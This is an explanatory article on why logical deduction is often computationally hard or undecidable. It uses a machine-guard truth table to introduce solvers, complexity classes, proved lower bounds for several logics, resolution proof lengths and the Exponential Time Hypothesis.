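# Why logical deduction often cannot be finished, and what an unfinished analysis is worth

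## What does a deductive system do, and what is a partial analysis?

A deductive system is a computer program that works out what follows from a set of statements. The user gives it some statements to take as true, called premises, and asks whether another statement, the conclusion, follows from them. The program then applies fixed rules of logic until it can answer. Such programs belong to symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit statements that a person can read, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* describes building a deductive program as "providing an algorithmic description to a formal calculus," which means turning a system of logical rules that a person could follow on paper into instructions for a computer. Engineers use these programs to check,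 for example, whether the requirements for a circuit board or a conference timetable contradict one another.

A deductive system can be exactly right, but it can also take far longer than anyone can wait. If it stops early, its result is a partial analysis. The term also covers the result of a reasoner designed to examine only part of the question.

### The machine guard

Consider, for example, a machine with a cutting blade behind a door. Three true-or-false variables describe its state at any moment: whether the door is open, whether the motor has power, and whether the blade is running. Two rules serve as premises.

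1. If the door is open, the motor has no power.
2. If the blade is running, the motor has power.

The designer wants to know whether a further statement follows, namely that the blade never runs while the door is open.

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. A situation here is a choice of true or false for each of the three variables, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations, and a truth table lists them all.

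| Row | Door open | Motor has power | Blade running | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | holds | holds | holds |
| 2 | no | no | yes | holds | fails | holds |
| 3 | no | yes | no | holds | holds | holds |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | holds | holds | holds |
| 5 | yes | no | no | holds | holds | holds |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | holds | fails | fails |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | fails | holds | holds |
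| 8 | yes | yes | yes | fails | holds | fails |

Both rules hold in rows 1, 3, 4 and 5, and so does the conclusion. The other four rows do not count, because at least one rule fails in each. The two rules therefore entail the conclusion.

A counterexample is a situation that satisfies the premises but violates the conclusion. The guard has no counterexample. If the designer deletes rule 1, however, row 8 becomes one, because the door is open, the motor has power, the blade is running, and the only remaining rule holds.

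A proof leads from the premises to the conclusion in steps, each allowed by a rule of logic, and it can reach the same answer as the table without listing the rows. Suppose the door is open and the blade is running. Then the motor has power by rule 2 but has none by rule 1, which is a contradiction, so the door cannot be open while the blade is running. On a larger problem, a proof can take far less work than a table, provided a short proof exists and someone finds it.

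Neither method checks whether the premises are true. Many real blades keep turning for some seconds after the motor loses power, and for a machine with such a blade, rule 2 is false. The derivation is still correct, but an operator who relies on it can lose a finger. A separate problem is that every conclusion follows from premises that contradict one another. Suppose an engineer describing a test adds "the door is open" and "the blade is running" to the two rules. No row satisfies all four premises, so there is no row in which the premises are true and a conclusion is false. Careful users therefore check first that their premises can all be true at once.

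A reasoner is sound if the premises entail everything it reports as proved, and complete if it eventually proves everything the premises entail. Neither property is worth much alone, because a program that never reports a proof is sound, and one that reports every statement as proved is complete. A question is decidable if some program always stops with the right yes or no. Entailment is decidable in propositional logic, the logic of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", because checking a truth table always finishes. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that entailment is undecidable in first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there is".

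### How the cost grows

Each additional variable doubles the number of rows in the table. Ten variables need 1,024 rows, and thirty need just over a billion. A computer that checks a billion rows a second would finish the thirty-variable table in about one second. Sixty variables would take it more than 36 years, and ninety would take about 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

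Seconds depend on the computer, so theorists count steps instead. As Mole (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity*, computer scientists gauge how complex a task is by asking how many simple operations it takes. They relate that count to the size of the input, which for a number is its length in digits and for a formula may be the number of variables or of separate conditions. Inputs of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. The usual measure is therefore the worst case, the longest running time over all inputs of a given size:

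t(n) = max { time(x) : |x| = n }

Here |x| is the size of the input x, and time(x) is the number of steps that the program takes on it.

The growth rate of t(n) matters most. If a program needs n² steps, doubling the size of the input quadruples the number of steps. If it needs 2ⁿ steps, doubling the size of the input squares the number of steps, which is how one second turned into 36 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the difference with two questions about whole numbers. Euclid's algorithm determines whether two numbers have a common factor. It needs at most about five divisions for each decimal digit, so a pair of 400-digit numbers takes no more than 2,000 divisions. Trial division looks for a factor of a single number by trying the smaller numbers in turn. The divisions it needs grow in proportion to the number itself, and no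 computer could carry them out for a 400-digit number.

Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed in 1965 that computers can feasibly answer a question exactly when they can do so in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n. Most theorists accept this, though it is a rough guide. A program that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps runs in polynomial time but will never finish in practice. Some exponential-time programs are fast on large inputs, such as one that takes 2 to the power 0.000001n steps, which is only two steps when n is one million.

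Five classes of questions recur in discussions of logical reasoning. Two of them depend on the idea of a certificate, a finite record that a simple program can check without repeating the search that produced it.

- P contains the questions that some program answers in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time.
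- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate.
- PSPACE contains the questions that some program answers with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the questions that some program answers within 2 to the power of some polynomial in n steps.

Every question in P also belongs to the other four classes. Theorists have proved that EXPTIME contains questions outside P, but have only conjectured that NP does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many regard this conjecture as the most fundamental one in theoretical computer science.

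### Entailment as a search for a counterexample

A solver is a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. Most solvers take a list of conditions rather than a question of the form "does this follow?" They try to find a situation that makes all the conditions true, or to show that there is none. When the conditions form a formula of true-or-false variables, the problem is called SAT, short for satisfiability.

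A user can turn any entailment question into a question of this kind by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises. Suppose first that the premises entail the conclusion. Every situation that makes the premises true then makes the conclusion true as well, so no situation makes the premises and the negated conclusion true together. Now suppose that the premises do not entail the conclusion. By the definition of entailment there is some situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and that situation satisfies the whole list. In symbols, premises A₁ to Aₖ entail a conclusion C exactly when

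A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₖ ∧ ¬C

is unsatisfiable, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". For the guard, the user gives the solver four conditions: rule 1, rule 2, "the door is open" and "the blade is running". Nothing satisfies all four, so the conclusion follows.

*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) describes the same procedure. It defines a common input language for SMT solvers, which are programs that add arithmetic and data types to SAT. To check that p implies q, the user asserts p and "not q", then asks whether the two are satisfiable together. *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial for the SMT solver cvc5, gives an example with three conditions: all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, and Socrates is not mortal. The solver returns "unsat", which proves that Socrates is mortal. Newcomers often find the labels confusing because "unsat" sounds like a failure, even though it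 establishes the conclusion.

The translation also swaps "yes" and "no", so a single row certifies the opposite answer. SAT belongs to NP because one satisfying row certifies a "yes", and anyone can check that row quickly. Propositional entailment belongs to coNP because one counterexample certifies a "no", while a "yes" is a claim about all 2ⁿ rows, which no single row can certify. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Cook, 1971) made this kind of question central to complexity theory by showing that a program given instant answers about which formulas are tautologies, true in every row, could settle every question in NP in polynomial time.

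### Proved, refuted, unknown

A conclusion either follows from its premises or does not, but a reasoner can give three answers. "Proved" means that the reasoner has shown that no counterexample exists. "Refuted" means that it has found one. "Unknown" means only that its search has done neither, so the conclusion may or may not follow. The corresponding SMT-LIB terms are "unsat", "sat" and "unknown". Barrett and colleagues define "unknown" to mean that the search was inconclusive "because of resource limits, solver incompleteness, or other reasons".

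The right response to an "unknown" depends on its cause. If the solver timed out, it reached its time limit without finding a proof or a counterexample, and a longer run might settle the question. If the solver's method is incomplete for that kind of problem, more time may not help. The cvc5 tutorial gives the command for finding the reason.

Solvers can supply evidence along with the answer. After "unsat", some can print a proof and a contradictory subset of the conditions. In the Socrates example, that subset contains all three conditions, because removing any one of them removes the contradiction. After "sat", a solver can print values that make the conditions true, and for an entailment question those values are the counterexample. A solver may also print values after "unknown", but the standard requires the values to satisfy every condition only after "sat", so the user still has to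 check them.

"Refuted" also means only that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, and the conclusion may still be true. In the machine without rule 1, row 8 satisfies rule 2 but has the blade running behind an open door, so the conclusion does not follow from rule 2. The machine may still never have this accident, because rows 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 also satisfy rule 2 and are harmless.

Now suppose the program checks the original guard with the truth table and stops after row 5. It has examined five of the eight situations, and four of them satisfy both rules. None of the five violates the conclusion, but none could have, because the conclusion is false only when the door is open and the blade is running, which happens only in rows 6 and 8.

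An unsafe machine can produce the same results for these five rows. All five satisfy rule 1, so deleting that rule doesn't change their results: row 2 still breaks rule 2, the other four rows still pass, and no violation appears. But without rule 1, row 8 is a counterexample. Because the record of these five rows is the same whether or not the conclusion follows, it can't be a proof, and the correct answer for both machines is "unknown".

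The same amount of work would have been worth much more if the rows had been searched in a different order. For the machine without rule 1, a program that starts at row 8 and works upwards finds the counterexample at its first step and can stop. With both rules in place, it finds no violation in rows 8, 7, 6 and 5, which are the only rows where the door is open. The conclusion cannot fail in the other rows because the door is closed, so checking these four completes the proof. Checking five rows from the top does not prove the conclusion, because it could still fail in one of the remaining three.

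Someone making a safety argument claims that no situation within the stated assumptions leads to harm, which has the same form as the guard's claim. A real system usually has far too many situations for a program to examine one by one, so the argument needs either a proof that covers them all without listing them or a defensible account of what an unfinished search supports.

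## Which kinds of deduction are proved to need exponential time or more?

How long deduction takes depends on what the logic can express. A program can settle questions about simple if-then rules in time proportional to their length, but no program can settle every question in first-order logic. Theorists have proved that deduction in several logics in between needs exponential time or more. For others, including ordinary propositional logic, they only conjecture that it needs more than polynomial time.

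A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can translate every other question in the class into it in polynomial time. A fast program for a complete question would therefore give a fast program for every question in the class, because we could translate that question into the complete one and run the program on the result. The table also includes a class not yet defined, N2EXPTIME, which contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in doubly exponential time, meaning 2^(2^p(n)) for some polynomial p.

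| Logic | What it can express | Worst-case cost | More than polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn rules | If-then rules with at most one conclusion each | Linear time | No |
| Propositional logic | Any combination of "and", "or", "not" and "if" | coNP-complete | Conjectured; true if P ≠ NP |
| Quantified Boolean formulas | "For every" and "there is" over true-or-false variables | PSPACE-complete | Conjectured; true if P ≠ PSPACE |
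| ALC with general axioms | Classes of objects and relations between them | EXPTIME-complete | Proved |
| SROIQ | ALC plus counting, named objects and chains of relations | N2EXPTIME-complete (for consistency) | Proved |
| Presburger arithmetic | "For every" and "there is" over whole numbers with addition | At least 2 to the power 2^(cn) | Proved |
| First-order logic | "For every" and "there is" over any objects and relations | Undecidable | Proved; no time limit is enough |

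### From linear time to an open question

A Horn rule has any number of conditions, joined by "and", and at most one conclusion. Garg's *Horn and 2-SAT Satisfiability* lists three forms: an ordinary rule, a fact with no conditions, and a prohibition, whose conclusion is a contradiction. The machine guard fits this format. "If the blade is running, the motor has power" is an ordinary rule. "If the door is open, the motor has no power" becomes a prohibition, because an open door and a powered motor together lead to a contradiction.

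Forward chaining answers questions about such rules. For each rule, the program keeps a count of the conditions not yet established. Whenever it establishes a fact, it lowers the count of every rule that has this fact as a condition, and when a count reaches zero, it adds the rule's conclusion to the facts. For the guard, the user supplies "the door is open" and "the blade is running". The second fact brings the ordinary rule's count to zero, so the program adds "the motor has power". That brings the prohibition's count to zero, and the resulting contradiction proves that the blade cannot run while the door is open. The program handles each condition in each rule at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the total length of the rules. William Dowling and Jean Gallier published linear-time algorithms for Horn rules in 1984.

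Horn rules cannot have alternatives in their conclusions, so "if the alarm sounds, the door is open or the sensor is faulty" is not a Horn rule. When the alarm sounds, the program cannot add either alternative to its facts and has to consider both cases. Forty such rules can produce 2⁴⁰ combinations of cases, about a trillion, although a good program may not need to check them all.

Propositional logic allows "or" anywhere in a formula, and deciding entailment in it is coNP-complete, which follows from Cook's theorem of 1971. A program can therefore decide every such entailment in polynomial time if and only if P equals NP, which is an open question.

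A quantified Boolean formula introduces its true-or-false variables with "for every value of x" or "there is a value of y". It can express questions about moves and replies, such as whether every possible fault has a controller setting that keeps the machine safe whatever fault comes next. A program can evaluate the formula by trying both values of the first variable, then both values of the second for each of those, and so on. This needs little memory, because the program can reuse the space from one attempt in the next, but it may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of values for n variables.

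Evaluating these formulas is PSPACE-complete. Propositional entailment is the special case in which every variable is quantified by "for every", so the general problem is at least as hard. It also seems to lack short certificates, because showing that a good reply always exists might require a plan with a separate branch for each sequence of faults. Even so, nobody has proved that PSPACE contains a question outside P. The conjecture that it does is safer than P ≠ NP, because it follows from P ≠ NP and could still be true if P and NP are equal.

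### The first proved barrier

Proving that a question needs a lot of time means ruling out every fast program, including ones nobody has thought of. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) found a way to do this in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. They counted steps on a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes.

The argument starts with a time limit T(n) and a list of all the programs that keep to it. A new program simulates the listed programs one after another and, for each of them, gives the opposite answer on at least one input. The new program therefore differs from every program on the list, so no program that keeps to the limit can give the same answers on all inputs.

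The new program needs more time than the programs it simulates. In Hartmanis and Stearns's construction, a simulation of T(n) steps costs up to T(n)² steps times a constant, and the constant differs from one simulated program to the next. A second, larger limit U(n) leaves enough room if it eventually outgrows T(n)² by any constant factor. The result, now known as the time hierarchy theorem, is this:

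if T(n)² / U(n) → 0, some question has a program that keeps to U(n) steps but none that keeps to T(n) steps.

Both limits must be functions that a machine can count off as it runs, as the usual ones are. Let T(n) be 2ⁿ and U(n) be 8ⁿ. The ratio T(n)²/U(n) is then 4ⁿ/8ⁿ, or 1/2ⁿ, which goes to zero. Some question therefore has a program that answers it within 8ⁿ steps but none that answers it within 2ⁿ. Since 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every polynomial, this question is in EXPTIME but not in P.

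The question in the proof is artificial, but completeness extends the result to questions that people do ask. If a polynomial-time program could answer some EXPTIME-complete question, anyone could translate the artificial question into that one and answer it in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out. This argument does not depend on any assumption about P and NP, so every EXPTIME-complete question is proved to lie outside P.

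Reasoning in ALC with general axioms is proved to need at least exponential time. ALC is a description logic, a language for defining classes of objects and the relations between them. For example, an axiom might require every machine with a blade to have a guard as one of its parts. General axioms apply to all objects, including those that must exist because of other axioms, and this causes much of the difficulty. Without general axioms, reasoning in ALC is only PSPACE-complete.

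A few axioms can require a very large number of objects, as in the case of a binary counter. Suppose forty classes represent the forty digits of a binary number, and an object belongs to a class when the corresponding digit is 1. A few short axioms per digit can require every object to have a successor whose number is one higher, with the highest number followed by zero. If any object exists, there must then be at least 2⁴⁰ different objects, about a trillion, although the axioms fit on a few pages.

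A program might recognise the pattern in a huge situation without writing it out, so size alone does not prove that the question is hard. The hardness proof uses axioms of the same general kind to describe an arbitrary exponential-time computation step by step, so that answering the logical question gives the result of the computation. Exponential time is also enough, because a program can list every combination of classes that an object might belong to, then repeatedly strike out those that require a successor no remaining combination can supply. The list has exponentially many entries and each round removes at least one, so the process ends within exponential time.

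A proof that a logic is EXPTIME-complete may guarantee less than 2ⁿ steps, because the translation from the artificial question may make the question longer. If it turns n symbols into n², and the original question needs 2ⁿ steps, then the guarantee is only that a translated question of n symbols needs at least about 2 to the power √n steps. This is far smaller than 2ⁿ, but it still grows faster than every polynomial, and for n = 10,000 it is already 2¹⁰⁰. To find the exponent for a particular logic, theorists have to check how much the translation lengthens the question.

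The next logic in the table, SROIQ, underlies OWL 2, the World Wide Web Consortium's language for ontologies. An ontology is a formal vocabulary with axioms, for example for diseases or machine parts. SROIQ can express everything ALC can, and it can also name individual objects, count ("at most one motor"), reverse a relation and chain relations ("a part of a part is a part"). Yevgeny Kazakov proved in 2008 that checking whether a set of SROIQ axioms is consistent is N2EXPTIME-complete. He attributed the increase in complexity over earlier, similar logics to the chains of relations. As with SAT, entailment is the same question with "yes" and "no" swapped.

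Doubly exponential functions quickly become too large to be practical. The value of 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about four billion for n = 5, about 18 billion billion for n = 6, and a 309-digit number for n = 10. SROIQ's lower bound on reasoning time is also proved outright, using a later version of the time hierarchy theorem that covers questions defined by certificates.

Presburger arithmetic looks much more modest. It consists of statements about the whole numbers from zero upwards that use addition, equality, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", but no multiplication of one variable by another. "Every number is either y + y or y + y + 1 for some y" is a typical true sentence. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide the truth of all such sentences. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, then proved that any such program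 is sometimes extremely slow. There is a constant c above zero such that, for every decision program and every sufficiently large n, some sentence of length n keeps the program running for more than

2^(2^(cn))

steps. The proof relies on short sentences that express multiplication for all numbers up to an enormous bound, which is enough to describe very long computations.

The constant c in Presburger arithmetic's lower bound of 2^(2^(cn)) steps determines how long a sentence must be before the bound becomes impractically large. If c were 0.01, for example, the bound would be about four billion steps for a sentence of 500 symbols and a 309-digit number of steps for one of 1,000 symbols. Fischer and Rabin proved a smaller lower bound, 2^(cn), for the real numbers with addition. Ferrante and Rackoff described a decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic whose memory use stays within a doubly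 exponential bound, so the problem cannot be much harder than the lower bound implies.

Fischer and Rabin's bounds also hold for nondeterministic procedures, which may guess and count as successful if any guess works, so the difficulty is not due to bad luck in the search. The same bounds apply to the length of the shortest proofs, for any complete set of axioms that a program can easily recognise. For some true sentences of moderate length, even the shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down.

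### First-order logic

The symbols of Presburger arithmetic have a fixed meaning, addition on whole numbers, but first-order logic lets the user introduce any relations and describe them with premises. Such premises can describe the complete run of any computer program, which makes entailment undecidable.

The question of whether a general method exists is called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing framed it as a search for a mechanical process that determines whether a given formula is provable. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed that no such process exists for first-order logic by extending his earlier result about systems that contain some arithmetic. Turing (1936) reached the same conclusion using machines. For each machine,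 he constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints the symbol 0. A program that could decide provability could therefore decide whether any given machine ever prints 0, which Turing had already shown to be impossible.

No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether that program ever prints 0. The proof again depends on giving the opposite answer. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. The program would print 0 if the report was "never prints 0", and stop without printing anything if the report was "prints 0". Either way the report would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the checker is always correct.

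First-order logic is undecidable, but a complete reasoner can still confirm every conclusion that follows from a set of statements. It runs for ever on some conclusions that do not follow, so the logic is called semi-decidable. *Applications of Herbrand's theorem*, a lecture from the Technical University of Munich, describes one such reasoner. The program negates the conclusion and names the objects that the statements require. It then applies the statements to more and more named objects and checks whether the results contradict one another, which is a propositional question. If the conclusion follows, the program will eventually reach a finite set of contradictory results, and in one of the lecture's examples three results are enough.

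If the conclusion does not follow, the program may never run out of names to consider. Suppose the premises are that device a is an alarm and that every alarm has a backup, which is also an alarm, and the conclusion is that some alarm is red. The program considers a, then the backup of a, then the backup of that backup, and so on forever. It never finds a contradiction, because the premises do not mention colour. A person sees immediately that the conclusion does not follow, and a better program could detect this too, but Church and Turing proved that no program can do so in every case.

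We also can't calculate in advance how long to search for a proof. Chen and Flum (2014) note in *On the complexity of Gödel's proof predicate* that undecidability rules out any computable bound on the length of the shortest proofs.

1. Suppose that a program could calculate, for every n, a number f(n) such that every valid sentence of length n has a proof of at most f(n) symbols.
2. Given any sentence of length n, one could compute f(n) and list every string of symbols up to that length. There are finitely many.
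3. A simple program can check whether each string is a proof of the sentence.
4. If one of them is, the sentence is valid. If none is, the sentence cannot be valid, because a valid sentence would have had a proof on the list.

If a program could calculate, from the length of any valid sentence, an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof, then checking every proof up to that bound would decide first-order logic, which is impossible. A bound exists for each sentence length, because there are only finitely many valid sentences of that length, but no program can calculate one for every length. Whatever formula an engineer uses to set a time limit, even a tower of exponents as high as the sentence is long, some valid sentence has no proof short enough to be found in that time. After a timeout, no general calculation can show how much longer to wait.

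### Questions about programs

Engineers often want to deduce whether a program ever deletes a file, answers every request or returns the right result. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) showed that almost all such questions are undecidable. Rice considered the set of numbers that a program produces. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide for every program whether its set has the property. The same holds for properties of a program's input-output behaviour, and this more general form is usually called Rice's theorem.

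The proof shows that answering any such question would also settle whether a program stops, which is undecidable for the same reason as whether it prints 0. Suppose that a program which runs for ever without producing anything lacks the property in question, and let Q be a program that has it. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument applies to the absence of the property.) For any program M, we can write a combined program that first runs M without showing its output and then behaves like Q. The combined program has the property if M stops, because it then behaves exactly like Q, and lacks it if M never stops, because it then stays silent for ever. A checker for the property could therefore be used to tell whether M stops.

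Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", and a search for that word always finishes. Rice also pointed out that special methods will exist for particular functions. A checker may be right about many programs and report "unknown" for the rest, but no checker can give a correct "yes" or "no" about the behavior of every program.

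Rice showed that the result also holds for programs that stop on every input, and even for a narrower kind in which every loop has a limit fixed before it starts. Each run of such a program finishes, but the property concerns its outputs on all inputs, and there are infinitely many of them.

### What a deadline changes

Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, not how long it takes, so a question with a time limit can be decidable. For example, a checker can decide whether a program prints 0 within T steps on a given input by running it for T steps.

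The time this check takes depends on T, the limit on the number of steps. Forty binary digits are enough to write a limit of about 1.1 trillion. On a computer that simulates a billion steps a second, the check can then take up to about 18 minutes, and each further digit doubles that maximum. The maximum time needed to run the program therefore grows exponentially with the length of the question.

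Deciding whether a program answers "yes" within T steps is EXPTIME-complete when T is written in binary, so no checker can always do it in polynomial time, even by analysing the program's text instead of running it. For any question in EXPTIME, some program finds the answer within 2^p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial and n is the length of the input. The question can therefore be translated into whether that program, given that input, answers "yes" within T = 2^p(n) steps. In binary this T is a 1 followed by p(n) zeros, so the translated question is only polynomially long. If a checker could always answer such questions in time polynomial in their length, every question in EXPTIME would belong to P, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

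Suppose a checker needs at most a billion steps to report whether a program prints 0 within a trillion steps. A contrary program can run this checker on its own text, with the limit set at a trillion steps, and then print 0 only if the checker reports that it won't. The whole run takes little more than a billion steps, far below the limit, so the report is wrong. A checker can avoid this error only by taking close to a trillion steps itself, so that the contrary program reaches the limit before it can contradict the report.

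Pérez-Acle (2026) concludes in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a time limit makes every requirement of this kind checkable, but that the check takes about as long as the full limit.

Whether the running time counts as exponential depends partly on notation. If the user wrote T as a trillion tally marks, the question would be a trillion symbols long and simulation would count as polynomial in its length, but the check would still take 18 minutes. Whatever the notation, for some programs no method that is always correct is much faster than running them.

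A deadline also limits only one run, while a claim that a program never does something has to cover every input. With inputs of forty binary digits, there are about a trillion runs, each of up to a trillion steps. Simulating them one after another at a billion steps a second could take 38 million years.

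## Does plain propositional deduction need exponential time?

For about 25 years, many researchers worked on the assumption that propositional deduction needs exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that it does not. Even if both proofs are right, deduction may still need far more than polynomial time, and one of the best-studied proof methods still needs exponentially long proofs. The table lists these claims separately because people often confuse them.

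| Claim | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No program decides every propositional entailment in polynomial time. | Open; equivalent to P ≠ NP |
| In a particular proof system, such as resolution, some entailments have only exponentially long proofs. | Proved for resolution in 1985 |
| Every program for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case (the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH). | Conjectured in 1999; OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have refuted it |

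3-SAT is the version of SAT in which every condition is an "or" of at most three variables or negated variables. The restriction makes little difference, because a program can rewrite any propositional formula in this form by adding new variables, and the formula grows only by a constant factor.

ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. A program that solved 3-SAT with n variables in 2 to the power √n steps would refute ETH, although its running time would still outgrow every polynomial.

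### Why a true entailment may have no short proof

One counterexample is enough to show that a conclusion does not follow, but showing that it does follow requires ruling out a counterexample in every row of the truth table. Sometimes a short argument covers all the rows at once, as it did for the machine guard, but nobody knows whether every conclusion that follows has such an argument.

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow stated this question precisely in 1979, in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*. They allowed any proof format in which a program can check a proof in time polynomial in its length, provided that the format has proofs for all true entailments and no false ones. Complete truth tables qualify, but they are exponentially long. Cook and Reckhow showed that some format has polynomial-length proofs for every true entailment if and only if NP = coNP. Such a format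 would put entailment in NP, because each proof would be a short certificate for "yes" that a program can check quickly. Since entailment is coNP-complete, every other problem in coNP would then be in NP too.

If P equals NP, then NP equals coNP, because a program that always answers in polynomial time can answer "no" as fast as "yes". Anyone who proved that every format sometimes needs very long proofs would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. Proving P ≠ NP would not show that long proofs are needed, because short proofs might always exist even if no fast program can find them.

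It is hard to prove anything about every possible program. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) concluded that a journal article claiming to prove P ≠ NP falls far short of a proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

### Three pigeons and two holes

Theorists have made more progress by fixing one proof system and measuring its proofs. Resolution, the system they understand best, has a single rule. It works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". From the clauses

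A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x

it derives A ∨ B, where A and B stand for any further alternatives. The rule is sound because x is either true or false. If x is false, A has to hold, and if x is true, B has to hold. To prove an entailment, one adds the negated conclusion to the premises and applies the rule until it produces the empty clause, which has no alternatives left and so cannot be true. Every unsatisfiable list of clauses has such a refutation.

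The standard hard example for resolution is the claim that three pigeons fit into two holes with no sharing. Six variables represent which pigeon is in which hole. For example, a₁ means that pigeon A is in hole 1. Three clauses require each pigeon to be in a hole, and six more forbid any two pigeons from sharing one.

| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | a₁ ∨ a₂, b₁ ∨ b₂, c₁ ∨ c₂ | Every pigeon has a hole |
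| 4–6 | ¬a₁ ∨ ¬b₁, ¬a₁ ∨ ¬c₁, ¬b₁ ∨ ¬c₁ | No sharing in hole 1 |
| 7–9 | ¬a₂ ∨ ¬b₂, ¬a₂ ∨ ¬c₂, ¬b₂ ∨ ¬c₂ | No sharing in hole 2 |
| 10 | a₂ ∨ ¬b₁ | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 11 | ¬b₁ ∨ ¬c₂ | Lines 10 and 8 |
| 12 | ¬b₁ ∨ c₁ | Lines 11 and 3 |
| 13 | ¬b₁ | Lines 12 and 6 |
| 14 | b₂ | Lines 13 and 2 |
| 15 | ¬a₂ | Lines 14 and 7 |
| 16 | ¬c₂ | Lines 14 and 9 |
| 17 | a₁ | Lines 15 and 1 |
| 18 | c₁ | Lines 16 and 3 |
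| 19 | ¬c₁ | Lines 17 and 5 |
| 20 | empty clause | Lines 18 and 19 |

Lines 10 to 13 show that pigeon B cannot be in hole 1, and the rest show that it cannot be in hole 2 either. The proof takes eleven steps, where a truth table would need 64 rows, but this advantage does not last as the problem grows. With 20 holes and 21 pigeons there are 420 variables and 4,221 clauses. A person can still count the pigeons and see at once that they do not fit. Resolution has no way to count, so it has to work through an enormous number of arrangements.

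Armin Haken proved this in 1985, in *The Intractability of Resolution*. He showed that, for some constant c > 0 and every large enough N, each resolution refutation for N + 1 pigeons and N holes contains at least 2^(cN) clauses. In 1996, Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi found a much shorter proof, which gives a lower bound of 2^(p/20) for p pigeons and p − 1 holes when p is large.

The proof uses only the situations in which p − 1 pigeons fill the holes, one each, and one pigeon is left out. In these situations "pigeon i is not in hole j" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole j", so one can rewrite every clause without negations. The proof then has three steps.

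1. Every refutation contains a very wide clause. For each line, count how many of the "every pigeon has a hole" clauses are needed to imply it in these situations. The count is at most 1 for a starting clause and p for the empty clause, and a resolution step at most adds the counts of the two lines it uses. Some line therefore has a count s between p/3 and 2p/3. For each of the s pigeons involved, there is a situation where that pigeon is left out and the line is false. Giving it the hole of any of the other p − s pigeons makes the line true, so the line has to mention that pigeon together with each of those holes. It therefore contains at least s(p − s) variables, which is at least 2p²/9.
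2. Now call a clause wide if it has at least p²/10 variables, and suppose that a refutation has fewer than 2^(p/20) wide clauses. There are fewer than p² variables altogether, so some variable occurs in at least a tenth of the wide clauses. Put that pigeon in that hole. All the clauses containing the variable become true and drop out, and a refutation for one pigeon and one hole fewer remains.
3. Repeat this. Each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining wide clauses, so after about 0.329p rounds none are left. But about 0.671p pigeons remain, and by step 1 their refutation contains a clause with at least 2(0.671p)²/9 variables. That is slightly more than p²/10, a contradiction.

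Haken's theorem applies only to resolution. A system that can add inequalities has polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle, because the pigeon clauses add up to at least N + 1 occupied places while the hole constraints allow at most N.

In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi's *Many Hard Examples for Resolution* showed that such formulas are typical of a large family. If 6n clauses of three variables each are chosen at random from n variables, then with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, the formula is unsatisfiable and every resolution refutation of it has at least (1 + ε)ⁿ clauses, for some fixed ε > 0. This bound is exponential in the number of variables. Haken's bound, 2^(cN), is exponential only in about the square root of the number of variables, because the pigeonhole formula has N(N + 1) of them.

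These theorems matter in practice because most SAT solvers, when they report "unsatisfiable", have in effect built a resolution proof.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A program that does not rely on resolution might be faster, and for 3-SAT it is easy to improve on the truth table. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) cites a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer whose running time for n variables grows like φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables that is about 8 × 10²⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for the truth table. Later algorithms lowered the base further, but it stayed above 1, so the time was still exponential.

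Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that no one can push the base arbitrarily close to 1. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, state it, ETH is the claim that

there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time.

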